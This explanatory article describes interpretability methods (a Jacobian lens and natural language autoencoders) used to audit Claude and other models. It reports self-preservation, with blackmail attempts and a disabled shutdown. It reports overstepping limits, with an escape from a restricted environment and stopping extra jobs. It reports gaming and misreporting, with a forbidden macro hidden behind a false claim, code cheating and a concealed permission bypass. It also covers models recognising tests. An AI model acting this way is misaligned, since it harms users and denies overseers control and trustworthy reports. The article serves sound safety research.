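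1. For one layer and one position in a text, calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the residual stream would change the stream after the last layer, at that position and all later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives a single table, J, for each layer.
3. To read a new activation h, multiply it by J and then by the unembedding. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

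Apart from some rescaling, the formula is

scores = unembedding × J × h

Suppose raising one entry of the stream raises the score for "rabbit" at a rate of 4 in a poem and 2 in a recipe. The average is 3, so if that entry is 0.5 on a new prompt, it adds 1.5 to the score for "rabbit". Averaging removes the effect of any one context and leaves what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J, and its readings are often meaningless in earlier layers.

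Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. They then split the model's representations of various concepts into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

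Claude also reasons with this small part of its activations. When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the lens and then, a few layers later, "seven". They call this part a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which many processes in the brain share a limited set of contents. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. An audit depends only on whether the lens shows what Claude is reasoning about, not on whether Claude is conscious. *J-Space*, an explanation by an outside writer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

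If a model has to reason its way to a deception, words related to the deception may well appear in the lens. But most of a model's processing happens outside the workspace. For instance, Claude can end a line of text at the right length without the length appearing in the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned habit might become automatic in the same way if training reinforced it enough.

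### What auditors saw through the lens

In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The table shows some of the words that ranked high in the lens's output while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading, before it had written anything.

| Point in the prompt | Words in the lens |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | leverage, compromise, scandal |
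| Announcement of the shutdown | threat, survival, preservation |
| End of the prompt | leverage, threatening, solution |

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. Claude then wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. The ordinary runs alone would have supported 95% confidence that the blackmail rate was below about 1.7%, but only for a model that could recognise the test.

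In the other 167 runs Claude still didn't attempt blackmail, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test. Removing the representations of "fake" and "sham" may also have changed more than Claude's belief about being tested, because a model might use them to judge honesty in general.

The lens also gave a clear result on the model from the auditing game. It ranked "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" The two words never appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens didn't show them. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

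A second flawed model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When someone asked it for a program to check credit card numbers, "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens, although nothing in the request invited cheating. These words were already prominent after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may therefore be a warning sign, but they do not prove that the model would cheat.

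The lens has other limits. It can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack hidden in text that a model reads, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words relate. If "deceive" and "user" are both in the list, the model could be planning to deceive the user or considering the risk that someone else will. The researchers can't interpret some readings, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

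### Activations translated into prose

A natural language autoencoder gives a fuller reading, in sentences. It consists of two copies of the model under study.

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

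Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the share explained is 0.7. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model reading the text would be thinking about. Some of what the verbaliser writes may therefore come from Claude's guesses about how models think.

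Several checks suggest that the descriptions still contain real information. The reconstructor does almost as well when researchers paraphrase the descriptions or translate them into French, so the two copies don't seem to rely on a hidden code. The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. In the description for the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, they changed every "rabbit" to "mouse". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude Opus 4.6's activations. The steering worked about half the time, and the line then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

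The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often true. But researchers could check this only for claims about the text, so they don't know whether claims about the model's thoughts follow the same pattern. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it could also infer a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain.

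For this reason, the researchers use the tool mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. It helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, a fault that nobody had planted. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and got a reply in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

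In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

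### Measuring a belief that nobody can see

The same tool can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. The researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports rates of 26% for a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% for real conversations.

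Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed about whether it was being tested, so researchers can only change something that ought to affect that belief and see whether the measurement changes too. The measurement fell or stayed the same when they rewrote tests to look more like real use, and rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was being tested.

These results support comparisons between sets of tests, but the percentages depend on the method. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, checking 50 per response would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested in more responses than the method flagged, because the 50 tokens often missed the short passage where it did so.

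Gurnee and colleagues compared this measure with a simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" in the Jacobian lens. When they compared a position the autoencoder had flagged with one it had not, the flagged position had the higher lens score about 85% of the time. Agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but both could be responding to test-like text rather than to the model's belief about that text.

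The lens also takes less computation than an autoencoder. It needs one multiplication by a table for each layer it reads, while an autoencoder writes about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every token of a 1,000-token answer would therefore take half a million tokens.

### The auditing game again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited the model with the planted objective. Their agents could find the objective without the training data, using only conversation and the natural language autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found an autoencoder output describing this as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder's training text had not included the invented paper, but the autoencoder had started as a copy of the model and so already contained the information the model had learned. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help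 the agents.

Success depended on which layer of the model the agents examined. An autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle revealed the objective, but one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through showed only individual biases. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there, and auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information.

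The autoencoder also gave agents no further benefit when they could search only the early training data, which contained the invented paper. They typed something like "reward model" and found the paper almost immediately. When agents could search all the training data, they did worse because they assumed that the cause lay in the later stages of training and searched there. The autoencoder did help in that case.

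Gurnee and colleagues compared agents using different tools on 18 claims about six conversations. Agents with the Jacobian lens did about as well as those with natural language autoencoders on four conversations and clearly worse on the other two. On the Russian reply, for example, the lens showed nothing Russian before "vodka". The correct answers came from the earlier study with natural language autoencoders, which gave that tool an advantage. If it had produced a wrong explanation of a conversation, an agent that repeated the error would have scored well.

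### Knowing and unknowing misconduct in the Mythos models

Auditors had real misconduct to investigate in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an earlier version escaped from a restricted environment and publicised how. In another case, someone asked the model to stop one job and it stopped several. The system card also describes Anthropic's findings on cover-ups, including a case in which the model concealed a way around its permissions.

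A transcript shows what a model did but may not show whether it misunderstood its instructions or knowingly broke them. In some cases where a model broke its instructions, Anthropic found that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output didn't discuss this, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes this as the model thinking about how to avoid detection.

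Comparing the program with the instructions would have exposed the false statement without any internal tool. The internal evidence supports a particular explanation of that statement, which matters for what developers do next, because clearer instructions might fix a misunderstanding but are unlikely to fix an attempt to fool the grader.

Anthropic reports something similar about the later Claude Mythos 5. It still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals, and its internals indicate that it is aware at the time that these acts are transgressive. This is evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but it doesn't show why the model went ahead. A feature for wrongdoing could be active because the model is weighing whether to stop, or because it represents how other people would see the act. To tell which, researchers would have to change the feature and see whether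 the model's choice changes.

These investigations started from known acts, so they could not show how many similar acts went unnoticed. Models sometimes recognise tests, which makes that number harder to estimate. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card, an internal analysis found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic found that internal representations in Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

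### When instructions explain the behaviour

Researchers can sometimes explain apparent misconduct without examining a model's internals. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to act out of self-preservation. When the model learned partway through a series of tasks that it would soon be shut down, it sometimes disabled the shutdown so that it could finish.

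The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which was mostly about completing the tasks, and suspected that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model allowed it. Conflicting instructions therefore explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

The experiment could have missed a weaker preference for staying active that affects the model's choices only when its instructions allow it. The model might also have complied because it recognised the scenario as a test. Reading its activations could have provided evidence about either possibility, but the researchers would have had to show that they were reading them correctly.
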